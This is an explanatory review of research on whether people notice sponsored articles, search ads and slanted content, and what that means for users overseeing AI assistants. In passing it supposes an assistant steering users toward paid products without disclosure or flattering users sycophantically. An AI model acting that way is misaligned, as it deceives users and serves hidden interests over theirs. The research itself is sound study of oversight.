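# Whether people recognise sponsored or slanted content, and what this implies for AI oversight by users

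## What counts as recognising sponsored or slanted content?

Sponsored content is material that someone has paid to put in front of an audience. Slanted content leans systematically towards one side, whether or not anyone paid for it. Researchers in marketing, communication and law have run many experiments on whether ordinary people notice either kind.

In early 2017, for instance, Amazeen and Wojdynski showed American adults a 515-word web article that Bank of America had paid for, called "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking" (*The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, 2018). Some participants saw it on a Wall Street Journal page where the only disclosure was the words "partner content" in pale grey. Across all the labelled versions, only 9% of participants identified the article as advertising when asked afterwards.

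AI assistants raise the same problem in a less familiar form. An assistant might recommend a product because a company paid for the mention, or praise a weak business plan because agreeable answers scored well in training. Would the user notice, and how far can developers and regulators rely on users to notice?

Recognition means correctly judging that someone paid for content or that it is slanted. A disclosure is a label or statement that someone paid, such as "Ad" or "Sponsored".

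A search ad is a paid entry on a search results page, formatted much like the unpaid results. The likeness matters because consumers ordinarily expect relevance, not payment, to decide the ranking, according to letters that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, sent to search companies in 2013. *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) quotes these letters.

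Native advertising is paid content made to look like the articles around it. The FTC includes ads that resemble news, product reviews or entertainment, and the advertising industry's main trade group also counts search ads. An influencer sponsorship is a social media post whose author received money or another reward for publishing it.

Slant is a systematic lean in what a text selects, emphasises or omits. A slanted report can pass a fact-check, since every statement in it may be true. Whether a news report is slanted is also less clear-cut than whether Bank of America paid for the article, because calling a report slanted assumes some view of what a balanced one would have contained.

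In an AI assistant, steering means moving a user towards a choice or belief for a reason other than the user's interest, and sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users more than is warranted. Both can be misaligned behaviour, which is conduct that serves aims other than those the user or developer intends, whether someone designed it or training produced it. User oversight means relying on ordinary users to notice and report such behaviour. Sycophancy is an awkward case for user oversight because a flattering answer usually has no sponsor for the user to discover.

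### From seeing a label to discounting a message

Much of the research on recognition starts from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). Friestad and Wright argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what the audience knows. They used the term persuasion knowledge for people's beliefs about who is trying to persuade them, why and by what means. In their model, buyer and seller both pursue goals, and the buyer uses this knowledge to cope with the sales attempt, revising opinions of both the product and the seller. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes how the idea has since spread from consumer psychology into advertising research and many other fields.

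In the model, recognition triggers what Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning. Once a reader decides that the banking article is an advertisement, they read a friendly sentence about mobile banking as a sales claim rather than a reporter's observation. Until then, even a reader with good defences against advertising has no reason to use them.

People build persuasion knowledge from their own encounters and from talking to others, so it tends to lag behind new formats. Amazeen and Wojdynski argue this about native advertising, whose cues many readers have never learned. The same presumably applies at least as strongly to AI assistants, which most people have used for only a few years.

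Persuasion knowledge also differs from distrust, although researchers have often treated them as the same. Isaac and Grayson (2020), in *Priming Skepticism*, point out that the original concept included tactics that people trust and believe. A shopper may know that a money-back guarantee is a sales device and still reasonably take it as a sign of quality.

To allow for a sponsor's interest, a reader has to see the label on a page, understand it, infer the sponsor's interest from it and discount the message. Each of these four steps can fail separately.

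The most mechanical form of recognition is seeing the label. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes an experiment in which Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of viewers looked at it, and when it was in the middle, 90% did. Yet only 17% of viewers identified the articles as advertising (7% in a companion experiment). Even the worst-placed label was seen by more than twice that share, so most people who looked at a label must still have failed to identify the article as advertising.

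Some readers did not understand the label. "Presented by" and "brand voice" do not plainly mean "advertisement". Clearer wording still leaves a good deal of confusion. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users an advertorial (an advertisement written as an article) labelled "sponsored content". Sahni and Nair report that 27% of them thought a reporter or editor had written it, though some may simply have missed the label. Readers can also attach a label to the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment by Wojdynski, adding the sponsor's logo made people more likely to recognise the article as advertising, but also more likely to mistake the label for a separate display ad.

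Inferring an interest takes more thought. A reader may know that a bank paid for an article and never ask what the bank hoped to gain. But readers can also infer an interest without a label. Amazeen and Wojdynski counted it as recognition when participants said the article seemed to be promoting the company. Slanted news and sycophantic answers carry no label, so a person has to infer the interest from the content.

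Discounting means giving a message less weight because of its source's interest or slant. The FTC's (2015) case against disguised advertising relies on discounting, since knowing that something is an ad probably changes how much weight people give it, or whether they open it at all. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky (2015), in *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, add that government cannot police all advertising, so consumers have to protect themselves, and disguised ads prevent them from doing so. Similarly, the argument for user oversight of assistants is that developers and regulators cannot police everything assistants say, so users have to protect themselves.

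Some evidence suggests that people discount content they recognise as advertising. Participants who recognised the banking article as an ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. However, the researchers could not assign people to recognise an ad, and readers who already distrusted the publisher may have been quicker to spot one. Failing to discount an ad is also not always a mistake, since a hungry person may want to see an ad for a restaurant.

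Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people who reach each of the four steps get through it. Then only 41% (0.8⁴) end up discounting the message.

### Why the percentages differ so much

Researchers measure recognition in several ways, and the choice of method can change the result more than the choice of participants does. In the banking study, 48% of the 800 participants said yes when asked whether there had been any advertising on the page. The researchers then asked those people an open question about where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising. They counted only answers that pointed to the article or to the whole page, which brought the figure down to 9%.

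Much of the drop is probably real, because "yes" is a safe guess about any news page and counts as correct even if the participant only noticed a banner or imagined one. But an open question is hard, since participants have to notice, understand, remember and then describe what they saw. Forgetting alone may explain many of the failures. After a short distractor task, only 27% of the people who had read the article on the news site Vox could pick Vox from a list of five publishers, compared with 42% for the Wall Street Journal. People who forget whose website they were on may well forget a label they saw. Amazeen and Wojdynski also concede that some participants may have taken "advertising" to mean banners, and so answered no even though they knew a bank had paid for the article.

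A second approach doesn't rely on memory. Participants get a screenshot and mark everything on it that they think is an ad. This makes them search the page for ads, which people don't normally do when reading the news. Hyman and Franklyn used a related method in *Going Native*, asking respondents to judge 29 examples, 16 of them native ads. On average, 37% of respondents thought the native ads were paid content, against 81% for ordinary advertising. That 37% is about four times the figure from the banking study. The materials also differed, so the method can't explain the whole gap, but judging an item in plain view is a much easier test.

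Researchers can also ask people directly whether something was an advertisement, but the question creates the suspicion it is supposed to measure. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2018), researchers on an FTC-commissioned study of search and native ads in 2014 and 2015 avoided asking most participants directly. They relied on spontaneous comments, answers to general questions about particular items, and eye movements, and put the direct question only to the final group. Isaac and Grayson raise a related worry that experiments using sceptical prompts to get participants thinking about persuasion may produce scepticism the participants would not otherwise have felt.

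The last method is to observe what people do instead of asking them questions. Sahni and Nair ran an experiment with over 200,000 users of the restaurant-search app Zomato. Users saw paid listings with no label, with a typical small label, or with that label and a bold yellow highlight. If people who see the typical label behave like people who see no label, the label isn't working and the ads are deceiving them. If they behave like people who see the highlight, there is no sign of deception. Calls to the advertised restaurants were statistically indistinguishable between the typical label and the highlight, and higher with either than with no label.

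This behavioural evidence is good for measuring money and conduct, which matter legally because American law treats an ad as deceptive only if the misunderstanding would matter to people's decisions. It is weaker evidence of what people understood. Behaviour is averaged over a group, so it doesn't show what percentage of people recognised the ad, and someone who missed the label but would have called anyway looks the same as someone who read it and didn't mind.

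Unprompted measures are the closer guide to user oversight, because nobody asks users mid-conversation whether an assistant's last answer was an advertisement. Open questions miss people who notice something but don't mention it, but users who stay silent don't help developers either.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Even with better questions, the percentage of ads people recognise doesn't show whether they can tell ads from other content, because someone who calls everything an ad will recognise 100% of ads. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which a person says "yes, I saw that face" to all 25 faces from an earlier list. That person may have an excellent memory, or may be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. The test can distinguish the two only if it also includes faces that were not on the list.

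So researchers need both the hit rate, which is the share of sponsored or slanted items that people identify as such, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary items that they wrongly call sponsored or slanted. Many experiments on native advertising report only the hit rate, but the banking study also has some data on false alarms. Roughly 60 participants read a version of the article presented as ordinary journalism, with a reporter's byline and a display ad, and two of them said that the whole article was advertising. The researchers dropped those two from the analysis, but they were false alarms, at a rate of about 3%. That makes the 9% hit rate a little less impressive, though two people are far too few to draw conclusions from.

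Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every item gives the reader some feeling of "this looks like an ad", stronger on average for real ads but varying from item to item. The reader sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average feeling for ads and the average feeling for ordinary items, in standard deviations. To compute it, convert each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it, and subtract:

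d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A d′ of 0 means people flag ads no more often than other content. A person who flags 84% of ads and 16% of other content has a d′ of about 2.

Now take two invented groups of readers.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z-scores | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 10% | −0.52 and −1.28 | 0.76 |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.51 |

Group B catches twice as many ads, and a study that reported only hits would declare it the better group. It actually discriminates worse. Its members are readier to cry "ad" at anything. Percent correct doesn't reveal this: with equal numbers of ads and articles, both groups get 60% of their judgements right. But if Group A relaxed its threshold until it also flagged 40% of ordinary articles, it would catch about 69% of the ads, against Group B's 60%. (This assumes that the feelings follow normal curves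 of equal spread, the simplest version of the theory.)

How rare sponsored content is also matters to anyone who has to act on users' reports. Suppose that 10 items in 100 are sponsored. Group A flags 3 of them along with 9 unsponsored items, so a quarter of its reports are right. Group B flags 6 along with 36 unsponsored items, so only one in seven of its reports is right. Group B might still be more useful if missing a case does serious harm and checking a report takes little effort.

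Slant adds a complication because a reader's threshold for calling something slanted may shift with her politics. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate three things in people's judgements of true and false information: how well they tell the two apart, how ready they are to call anything true, and how much readier they are when the claim suits their own views (myside bias). The same distinctions are useful for slant. A reader who calls every unwelcome report slanted will be right about some of them, but will miss the slant in reports she agrees with.

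## Can people tell search ads from ordinary results?

Surveys over the past two decades have found that many people can't tell search ads from ordinary results, even though the distinction is clear and search engines label the paid ones. However, field experiments have found little sign that this harms people.

One of the earliest surveys was by Fallows (2005), for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a US research group. *Advertising Disclosures* (Edelman and Gilchrist, 2012) reports that only 38% of searchers in that survey knew there was a difference between paid and unpaid results. Of those who knew, 47% said they could always tell which were which. So by their own account, about 18% of all searchers could always tell.

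### Does clearer wording help?

Edelman and Gilchrist suspected that the labels were part of the reason people failed to recognise search ads. Until October 2010, Google, Yahoo and Bing marked most of their ads with some version of "sponsored", a word that one participant in an earlier interview study thought "sounds like charity". Google switched to "Ads" that November. The new word was clearer, but the label's area shrank from 616 pixels to 160.

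To test the wording, Edelman and Gilchrist had people search the live web through a special browser window, in which they secretly changed the labels. Each participant saw "Sponsored links", "Ads" or "Paid Advertisement", the phrase that the FTC had demanded in earlier cases. Everyone had to find three websites selling a particular inflatable mattress, and then three treatments for leukaemia. The researchers dropped people who saw no ads, apparently used a different window or clicked on unusually many links, which left 449 people in the analysis.

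After adjusting for differences in age, education, income and other characteristics, the "Paid Advertisement" group clicked on 25% fewer ads than the "Sponsored links" group and 27% fewer than the "Ads" group. The 27% figure depends heavily on that adjustment. In the mattress task, the unadjusted averages were 1.78 ad clicks per person with "Ads" and 1.64 with "Paid Advertisement", a drop of only 8%. The unadjusted drop from "Sponsored links" was 20%. In the leukaemia task, where people clicked on few ads anyway, the label made no detectable difference.

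Fewer clicks could mean that people understood the page better, or that a stern label discouraged them from clicking useful links. Edelman and Gilchrist favour the first explanation, because people who saw "Paid Advertisement" also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked. The label had its largest effects on people without a college degree and people with little online experience. The researchers found no significant difference between "Sponsored links" and "Ads".

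### The German study

Clicks measure recognition only indirectly. The most thorough study to measure it directly is *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017). It reports the results of a questionnaire and a series of tasks that a market research firm gave in December 2013 to 1,000 people chosen to represent Germany's online population.

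Participants first graded their own Google search skills on the German school scale, which has six marks. About 91% gave themselves one of the top two, "very good" or "good".

Most respondents knew roughly how Google makes its money. Asked to explain it in their own words, 81% mentioned advertising, although a quarter of these also mentioned sources of income that Google didn't have. 73% knew that a company could pay Google for a preferred listing, but only 58% of these thought it was possible to tell paid listings from unpaid ones. When the researchers asked how, just 37 people named all three signs that Google used at the time: different shading or layout, position above the ordinary results, and position to the right of them.

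Lewandowski and colleagues summarise these answers as showing that 42% of German internet users either did not know about paid listings or did not know how to tell them apart from ordinary results. This appears to be a mistake, because the 42% is a share of only the 733 people who knew about paid listings. Adding the 267 who did not know about them brings the figure to 57.5% of the whole sample.

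Participants then did marking tasks on five screenshots of Google results pages, the first of them pixelated so that only the layout was visible. They had to mark every ad on three of the pages and every unpaid result on the other two.

| Page | What to mark | Marked everything correctly | Confused at least one ad with an ordinary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelated | Ads | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Taxes | Ads | 35.0% | 18.0% |
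| "Buy glasses" | Unpaid results | 19.0% | 27.6% |
| Vivienne Westwood | Ads | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| "Buy laptop" | Unpaid results | 7.6% | 29.4% |

Only 1.3% of participants got everything right on all the pages.

Missing a single ad on a single page was enough to fail, so the 98.7% failure rate doesn't mean that those people couldn't recognise ads at all. On the taxes page, two-thirds of participants marked only ads, though just 35% found every one. Some people marked the ads on the right but missed those at the top, or the other way round.

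The laptop page was also a little unfair because it included a box of Google Shopping results, which participants had to mark as unpaid. Those listings were unpaid in 2013, but Google later turned them into ads.

But participants also mistook ordinary results for ads, and nearly a third did so at least once on the Vivienne Westwood page. These figures are shares of people rather than of results, so they can't be used to calculate a proper false alarm rate or d′. They do suggest that many people didn't know what to look for, and were not simply too trusting.

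A few people were consistently good at telling ads from ordinary results. Of every 1,000 people, 13 got every page right, whereas fewer than one would have done so if success on one page were unrelated to success on the others. Self-assessment did not predict success on the taxes page, where 34% of those who had given themselves the top grade marked everything correctly, compared with 37% of those who had given themselves a 2 and 33% of those who had given themselves a 3. What people knew about search ads was a better predictor. Among those who knew about paid listings, 47% of people who thought it possible to tell them from ordinary results got the taxes page right, compared with 25% of people who thought it impossible.

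### Do people choose ads because they miss the label?

*Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?* (Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann, 2017) also describes an experiment with the same 1,000 people. Participants imagined that they were entering a cooking competition and had searched for "calamari recipe". They then marked the results they would spontaneously click on. For half of them, the first two results had yellow shading and an info button, like Google's ads. The other half saw the same page without this labelling. All the results were actually unpaid.

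People who had done badly on the marking tasks chose the supposed ads about twice as often as people who had done well.

| | Chose first result, labelled as ad | Chose first result, no label | Chose second result, labelled as ad | Chose second result, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did well at marking | 21.6% | 64.4% | 13.7% | 55.6% |
| Did badly at marking | 40.3% | 58.0% | 28.3% | 38.5% |

Without labels, the two groups did not differ significantly, which supports the view that the gap comes from recognising ads and not from different tastes in recipes. But only 51 members of the group that did well saw the labelled page, so the 21.6% amounts to 11 people. The group's total of 96 people matches the 9.6% who made no wrong marks in the marking tasks but left some items out. It cannot be the 1.3% who got everything right, because there were only 13 of them.

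The table's second row shows that even people who had done badly at marking ads chose the first result much less often when it had an ad label (40% instead of 58%), so some of them must have noticed the label and avoided the result. Looking for ads on a simple page about squid is easier than finding every ad on a crowded page about laptops, and it is probably closer to what most searches require.

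### What the newest surveys show

Since 2013, Google has dropped the coloured shading and most of the right-hand ads from its results pages, so paid and unpaid results now look more alike. In 2022 it began to replace the "Ad" label with "Sponsored", which is close to the wording it abandoned in 2010.

The best recent figures come from the *Adults media use and attitudes report 2025* by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom found that 51% of adults who use search engines could identify sponsored links. The test was simpler than the German one. According to the technology news site DIGIT, people looked at a Google search and had to recognise that the top results were sponsored. Older people did better, with 59% of over-65s recognising this compared with 37% of 16- to 24-year-olds.

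*Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026) gives Ofcom's 2026 figure for adults who recognise search ads as 52%. Ofcom changed its survey method that year, so the one-point rise isn't meaningful. The 46% in Ofcom's *Adults media use and attitudes report 2023* (2023) isn't comparable either, because it counted only people who were both confident and correct. Children do somewhat worse than adults. Ofcom's *Childrens Media Literacy Report 2024* (2024) found that 40% of those who used search engines could recognise search ads.

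People are still much more confident than they are accurate. Ofcom surveyed 7,533 adults in late 2025, and 81% were confident that they could recognise advertising (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). That question covered advertising in general, so the gap between 81% and 52% is only a rough measure of overconfidence, but it fits the German finding that nearly everyone thinks they are good at searching.

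About half of British adults recognise a search ad when asked about it. This figure doesn't measure how often people mistake ordinary results for ads, and the share who notice an ad during an ordinary search could well be lower.

### Are people deceived in practice?

Sahni and Nair think surveys like these can't settle whether search ads deceive people, so they studied behaviour in an experiment on the restaurant app Zomato. They used people who saw the highlighted label, which was very hard to miss, as a proxy for fully informed users.

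The experiment had six groups of about 44,000 users each and involved 622 advertised restaurants. One group saw no ads. The others saw the same ads in the same positions, but with different labels.

| What users saw | Share who called the advertised restaurant |
|---|---|
| No ads | 0.030% |
| Ads with no label | 0.031% |
| "Ad" label | 0.068% |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.052% |
| "Ad" label and highlight | 0.047% |
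| "Sponsored" label and highlight | 0.058% |

Unlabelled ads produced hardly any extra calls to restaurants, and calls roughly doubled once the ads had a label. Neither adding the highlight nor changing "Ad" to "Sponsored" made a significant difference. If disguised ads tricked people into calling, calls should have been most common with no label and fallen as the label became more obvious.

These percentages are so small, though, that they imply only about 13 to 30 calls in each group, so the results of an experiment with 265,975 observations depend on well under 200 calls. The comparison between ordinary and highlighted labels is particularly imprecise. Based on Sahni and Nair's standard errors, the highlight could have cut calls by as much as 44% or raised them by as much as 13%. That result provides no evidence of deception, but it is far too imprecise to rule it out. The evidence that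 calls rose when the ads gained a label is much firmer, and if the ads had been deceiving people, labelling them should have reduced calls.

Sahni and Nair found that the extra calls from labelling ads came almost entirely from people who saw the ad, kept searching and later reached the restaurant through its ordinary listing. Of the people who clicked on a labelled ad, 85% went on to look at other restaurants. One explanation from economics for why labels help advertisers is that paying for an ad signals quality, because a restaurant willing to do so presumably expects diners to like the food. Users can only read that signal if they know they are seeing an ad. There was also some evidence that hiding the labels led to worse choices, since calls shifted towards restaurants with lower ratings.

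Sahni and Nair warn against applying their findings to all advertising. The ads on Zomato matched the user's location and the kind of meal they wanted, and people looking for somewhere to eat may welcome another suggestion. Irrelevant or badly labelled ads could have quite different effects, and so could articles on news sites that advertisers pay for.

### Would people prefer fewer ads?

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied the overall value of search ads to users. In a two-month experiment on 3.3 million Americans, a widely used search engine showed one group its normal pages. For the other group, it moved some of the ads from the main column to the right, which left more room for ordinary results. The normal pages had 20% more ads in the main column than the altered ones.

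People who saw more ads ran 2.47% more searches, and their usage remained higher after the experiment ended. This suggests that they did not dislike the ads. They clicked on ads 4.2% more often and on ordinary results 0.8% less often.

Sahni and Zhang give two reasons to doubt that people searched more because useless ads made it harder to find things. First, clutter makes searching harder only while it is on the page, so it can't easily explain why people kept searching more after the two groups' pages had become the same again. Second, the increase was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine. People annoyed by the ads might stay only because switching is a nuisance, but these users were presumably the most willing to leave, so they should have reacted worst.

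One explanation is that ads fill gaps in the ordinary results. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it. A new site has had little time to collect links, but it can reach users by advertising. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. More prominent ads also had the largest effect on usage in the states where the most local businesses had websites.

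This is good evidence that the extra ads were worth having on average, although in a separate survey that Sahni and Zhang cite, 76% of US adults called search ads annoying and 33% called them helpful. The experiment compared normal advertising with slightly less prominent advertising, so it doesn't show what would happen with no ads or twice as many. It also didn't test whether people recognised the ads. Someone who mistook an ad for an ordinary result and found what they wanted would be just as likely to come back as someone who had read the label.

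### How people can miss ads without being harmed

The two sets of findings mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. One difference is that Ofcom and the German researchers tested everyone, whereas Sahni and Nair's main result depends on the fewer than one in 1,000 users who called an advertised restaurant. In an article by Waikar (2018) for Stanford's business school, Sahni summarises the result as "people who respond to the ad can spot this kind of advertising". That could be true even if half of all users don't know which results are ads, provided that the other half make most of the calls.

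More importantly, an unnoticed ad harms someone only if they choose differently than they would have with full information and are worse off as a result. In the calamari experiment, the label changed people's choices, so some of those who missed it probably chose results they would otherwise have avoided. Yet they lost nothing, because everyone saw the same recipes. On Zomato, the label instead attracted people. And Sahni and Zhang's users seem to have been better off for seeing more ads, whether or not they knew they were ads.

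Lewandowski and colleagues accept part of this. They say an ad can be exactly what a searcher needs, and cite earlier research in which people rated ads and ordinary results as about equally relevant for shopping searches. When the advertiser and the user want much the same thing, failing to notice an ad does the user very little harm.

Advertisers and users don't always want the same thing. Edelman and Gilchrist mention search ads that sold counterfeit goods or tricked people into installing spyware. An average benefit across 3.3 million people can easily hide a few victims. It can also hide losses that the victims never discover. Suppose someone books a hotel through an ad and pays $20 more than they would have paid through the result below it. If they never compare the prices, they may be satisfied and use the same search engine next time. Measures of usage only detect harm that users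 notice or that puts them off coming back.

The recognition figures are therefore more relevant to user oversight. Users who benefit from an ad without recognising it as one are not harmed, but they couldn't have reported it if it had been harmful. Search users still have some protection, because ads usually carry a label and competing results appear just below them. They lose much of that protection if someone manipulates the ranking, or if an assistant includes a sponsored book in its recommendations without saying so.

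## Do readers recognise articles that advertisers paid for?

Most readers don't recognise sponsored articles as advertising. Across seven experiments, between 7% and 22% of people who read a labelled sponsored article could say afterwards that it was advertising. By comparison, half of British adults can pick out a search ad, though they were asked easier questions.

### Wording and position of the label

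Much of the later work builds on two experiments by Wojdynski and Evans (2016). In the first, 242 people read a web page with two stories, one ordinary and the other a native ad that quoted an executive of a made-up company. The ad came in twelve versions, combining four labels ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" and "presented by") with three positions on the page. Only 17 people identified it as advertising.

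The University of Georgia reports that readers were seven times more likely to identify the ad when the label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase. If half the readers saw each kind of wording, about 15 of the 17 who identified the ad saw the clearer words and about 2 saw a vaguer phrase. Even with the clearer words, about seven readers in eight missed the ad.

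In the second experiment, which used eye tracking, readers looked at labels in the middle of the page much more often than at labels at the top. The rate for labels at the bottom fell in between, at 60%. Readers were also more likely to recognise the article as advertising when the label was in the middle, and Wojdynski and Evans found that this was partly because they were more likely to look at it. Some readers therefore fail to recognise advertising because they never see the label, and publishers could help them by moving it.

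But most people who looked at the label still missed the ad. If viewers were split equally among the three label positions, about 63% looked at the label. Only 17% of all viewers recognised the ad, so at most 27% of those who looked at the label can have recognised it. This doesn't prove that the rest misunderstood the label, since people can look at two words without taking them in.

Label position may not reliably affect recognition. In *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure and Advertising Recognition*, Mule (2020) tracked the eye movements of 87 students at the University of Cape Town and found no significant difference in recognition between label positions, or even between pages with and without a label. With so few students, she could easily have missed a moderate effect.

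### Who recognised the banking article?

In Amazeen and Wojdynski's survey, 9% of readers recognised the Bank of America article as advertising. The survey had a larger and more representative sample, so it gives better estimates of how much a label can help.

| Feature of the label | Share who recognised the ad |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
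| Small pale grey text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red box | 11.0% |
| No sponsor's logo | 6.6% |
| Sponsor's logo | 10.5% |

The effect of the logo could be due to chance, but the effects of wording and prominence are probably real. Each figure averages over the other features, so more than 12% of readers would recognise a paid article if its label combined all the best features. Amazeen and Wojdynski's statistical model implies that the share would still be below one in five. They also cite evidence that publishers have toned down labels after advertisers complained that readers could spot them too easily.

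Each extra year of education raised the odds of recognising the ad by about a third. Each extra year of age lowered them by about 3%, so a 60-year-old had roughly 40% of the odds of a 30-year-old with the same education. In Ofcom's survey of search ads, however, over-65s did best, so neither young nor old people seem to be better at spotting advertising in general.

Amazeen and Wojdynski published a second paper based on 738 people from the same survey, so it is not a replication. They left out the roughly 60 people who saw the article presented as ordinary journalism. They also found that people who follow the news to be informed were more likely to recognise the ad.

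What people know about journalism also matters. Amazeen and Bucy (2019), in *Conferring resistance to digital disinformation*, showed each of 770 Americans one of two real paid posts from the New York Times. The oil company Chevron paid for one about global energy use, and the shoe brand Cole Haan paid for one about ballet dancers. Only 12% of participants recognised the post as advertising.

Before this, participants had answered ten multiple-choice questions about how news organisations work, and got 5.9 right on average. Each additional correct answer went with 46% higher odds of recognising the ad, after adjusting for age, education, news habits and other characteristics. Someone who got eight right had about four and a half times the odds of someone who got four right. Amazeen and Bucy measured this knowledge but didn't teach it, so the link may exist only because people who know how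 newsrooms work are more careful readers.

### How the question changes the answer

These low figures all come from open-ended questions, whereas Hyman and Franklyn, who asked about each native ad directly, got 37%.

In the Stanford tests by Wineburg and colleagues (2016), students searched the web to check claims. Amazeen and Bucy cite these tests as evidence that people are worse at recognising fake news than they believe. But such tests measure how well people check claims when a researcher has told them to, and newspaper readers get no such instruction.

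How researchers count the answers can affect the recognition rate as much as the question they ask. In Amazeen and Muddiman's *Saving media or trading on trust* (2017), 248 people read a real sponsored article, labelled "Sponsored Content", about how Ben & Jerry's turns ice cream into energy. Of these, 82 (33%) said that there had been advertising on the page. About 49 (20% of all readers) said that the article itself was an ad, for instance because of its tone or because it kept mentioning the company. Only 19 (8%) mentioned the label.

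The paper itself gives the last two figures as 60% and 23%, which look much better because they are shares of only the 82 people who had already said they saw advertising.

### False alarms

Some of the 82 were guessing or misremembering. A few described banner ads at the top or side of the page, but the page had none. In three of these papers, some people read an ordinary article, and their answers show how common such mistakes are.

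| Study | What counted as recognition | Sponsored article | Ordinary article | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen and Muddiman, readers without a warning | Said there was advertising on the page | 25% | 21% | 0.1 |
| Amazeen and Wojdynski | Said the article was advertising | 9% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Amazeen, online sample | Said the article was advertising | 20% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Amazeen, students | Said the article was advertising | 22% | 0% | – |

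The last two rows come from Amazeen (2021), in *Native advertising in a mobile era*, who tested 565 online workers and 82 students. She reused the banking and ice cream articles. The d′ values follow from the published percentages. (With no false alarms at all, d′ has no finite value.)

On the yes-or-no question, readers could barely tell sponsored articles from unsponsored ones. If 10 articles in 100 were sponsored, only about 12% of their "yes" answers would be right, compared with 10% if they picked articles at random. Amazeen's online workers missed most of the ads but seldom mistook other articles for ads, so about half of their "advertising" answers would be right.

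The 1.2 figure deserves caution for two reasons. Amazeen chose online workers partly because they tend to be younger and better educated, which makes them better than average at recognising sponsored articles. She also told half of the people who saw a sponsored article to read it carefully, but gave no such instruction to those who saw an ordinary one.

The false alarms are more important, because they show how rarely readers recognise marketing from the text alone. In Amazeen's experiments and in the banking study, the "ordinary" article was the sponsored one with a reporter's byline in place of the label. The text was still marketing, so readers who called it an advertisement were perceptive, and only 0% to 3% did. Some others may have found it gushing without suspecting that anyone had paid for it, but nearly all the recognition in these studies depended on the label. A user whose assistant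 slips a paid recommendation into an unlabelled answer is in the same position as readers of the unlabelled article.

### Ignorance, inattention or indifference?

A reader who doesn't report that an article is an ad may not know what the label means, may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and not cared. The reason matters because clearer wording helps only readers who don't understand the label, and a more prominent label helps only those who didn't notice it.

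Amazeen tested the effect of inattention. She told some of her students to read the article carefully to the end, because they would have to answer questions about its format, topic, author and source. She told the others to read only for as long as it interested them. Of the students told to read carefully, 28% recognised the article as an ad, compared with 8% of the others.

This comparison is unfair because the 8% appears to include all the students who saw the ordinary article and had no ad to recognise. Without them, the figure is about 15%, and the difference is eight students against four. The 28% is more informative on its own. These students knew they would be asked about who wrote the article, and the words "Sponsored Content by" and the company's name appeared in place of the author's name. Nearly three-quarters of them still didn't report that it was an ad.

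Screen size may matter too. Amazeen randomly assigned the students to a phone or a desktop computer, and 5% of those on phones recognised the ad, compared with 23% of those on computers. Those percentages represent only two and ten students, but the difference is plausible because a label is easier to miss on a small screen. De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker, in *The processing of native advertising compared to banner advertising*, tracked the eyes of 90 people on Facebook and also found that looking at the ads for longer increased recognition of them.

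The evidence for ignorance comes from the effects of wording and news knowledge, and from a warning that Amazeen and Muddiman gave to about half of their readers. They told these readers that someone other than the publisher had funded what they were about to read, and that this was called "sponsored content". Combining the paper's percentages gives about 26% of readers who called the article an ad with the warning, compared with about 13% without it. The warning may therefore have doubled recognition, but about three-quarters of the people who had just read an explanation of sponsored content still didn't recognise it. Similarly, 88% of Amazeen and Bucy's participants failed to recognise native advertising just after answering questions about it, including how threatening they found it.

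Indifference is the hardest explanation for low recognition to rule out. A reader might see that a bank paid for an article about banking, think nothing of it and soon forget. Amazeen's method was more likely to count such readers as having recognised the sponsorship, because participants first wrote down what they had been thinking as they read. She counted anyone who mentioned the sponsorship there, even if they later said they had seen no advertising. Recognition was still only 20% to 22%. Either few people noticed the sponsorship, or most of those who did thought it too unimportant to write down.

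Ignorance and inattention both contribute. But the warned readers and the careful students should have been much less ignorant and inattentive, and most of them still failed. This may be because people decide very early what kind of thing they are reading. Once they have taken a page for a newspaper article, a two-word label may not change their minds.

### What recognition does to readers' opinions

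People who recognise that an article is an ad seem to read it more critically. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that these readers argued against the article more than readers who didn't recognise it as an ad, and that those who follow the news to be informed also thought less of it.

In the banking study, people who recognised the ad also thought less of the publisher. They rated their attitude to it at 4.09 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.49 among those who didn't recognise the ad, and found it less credible. They rated advertising in general at 34 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), compared with 46.

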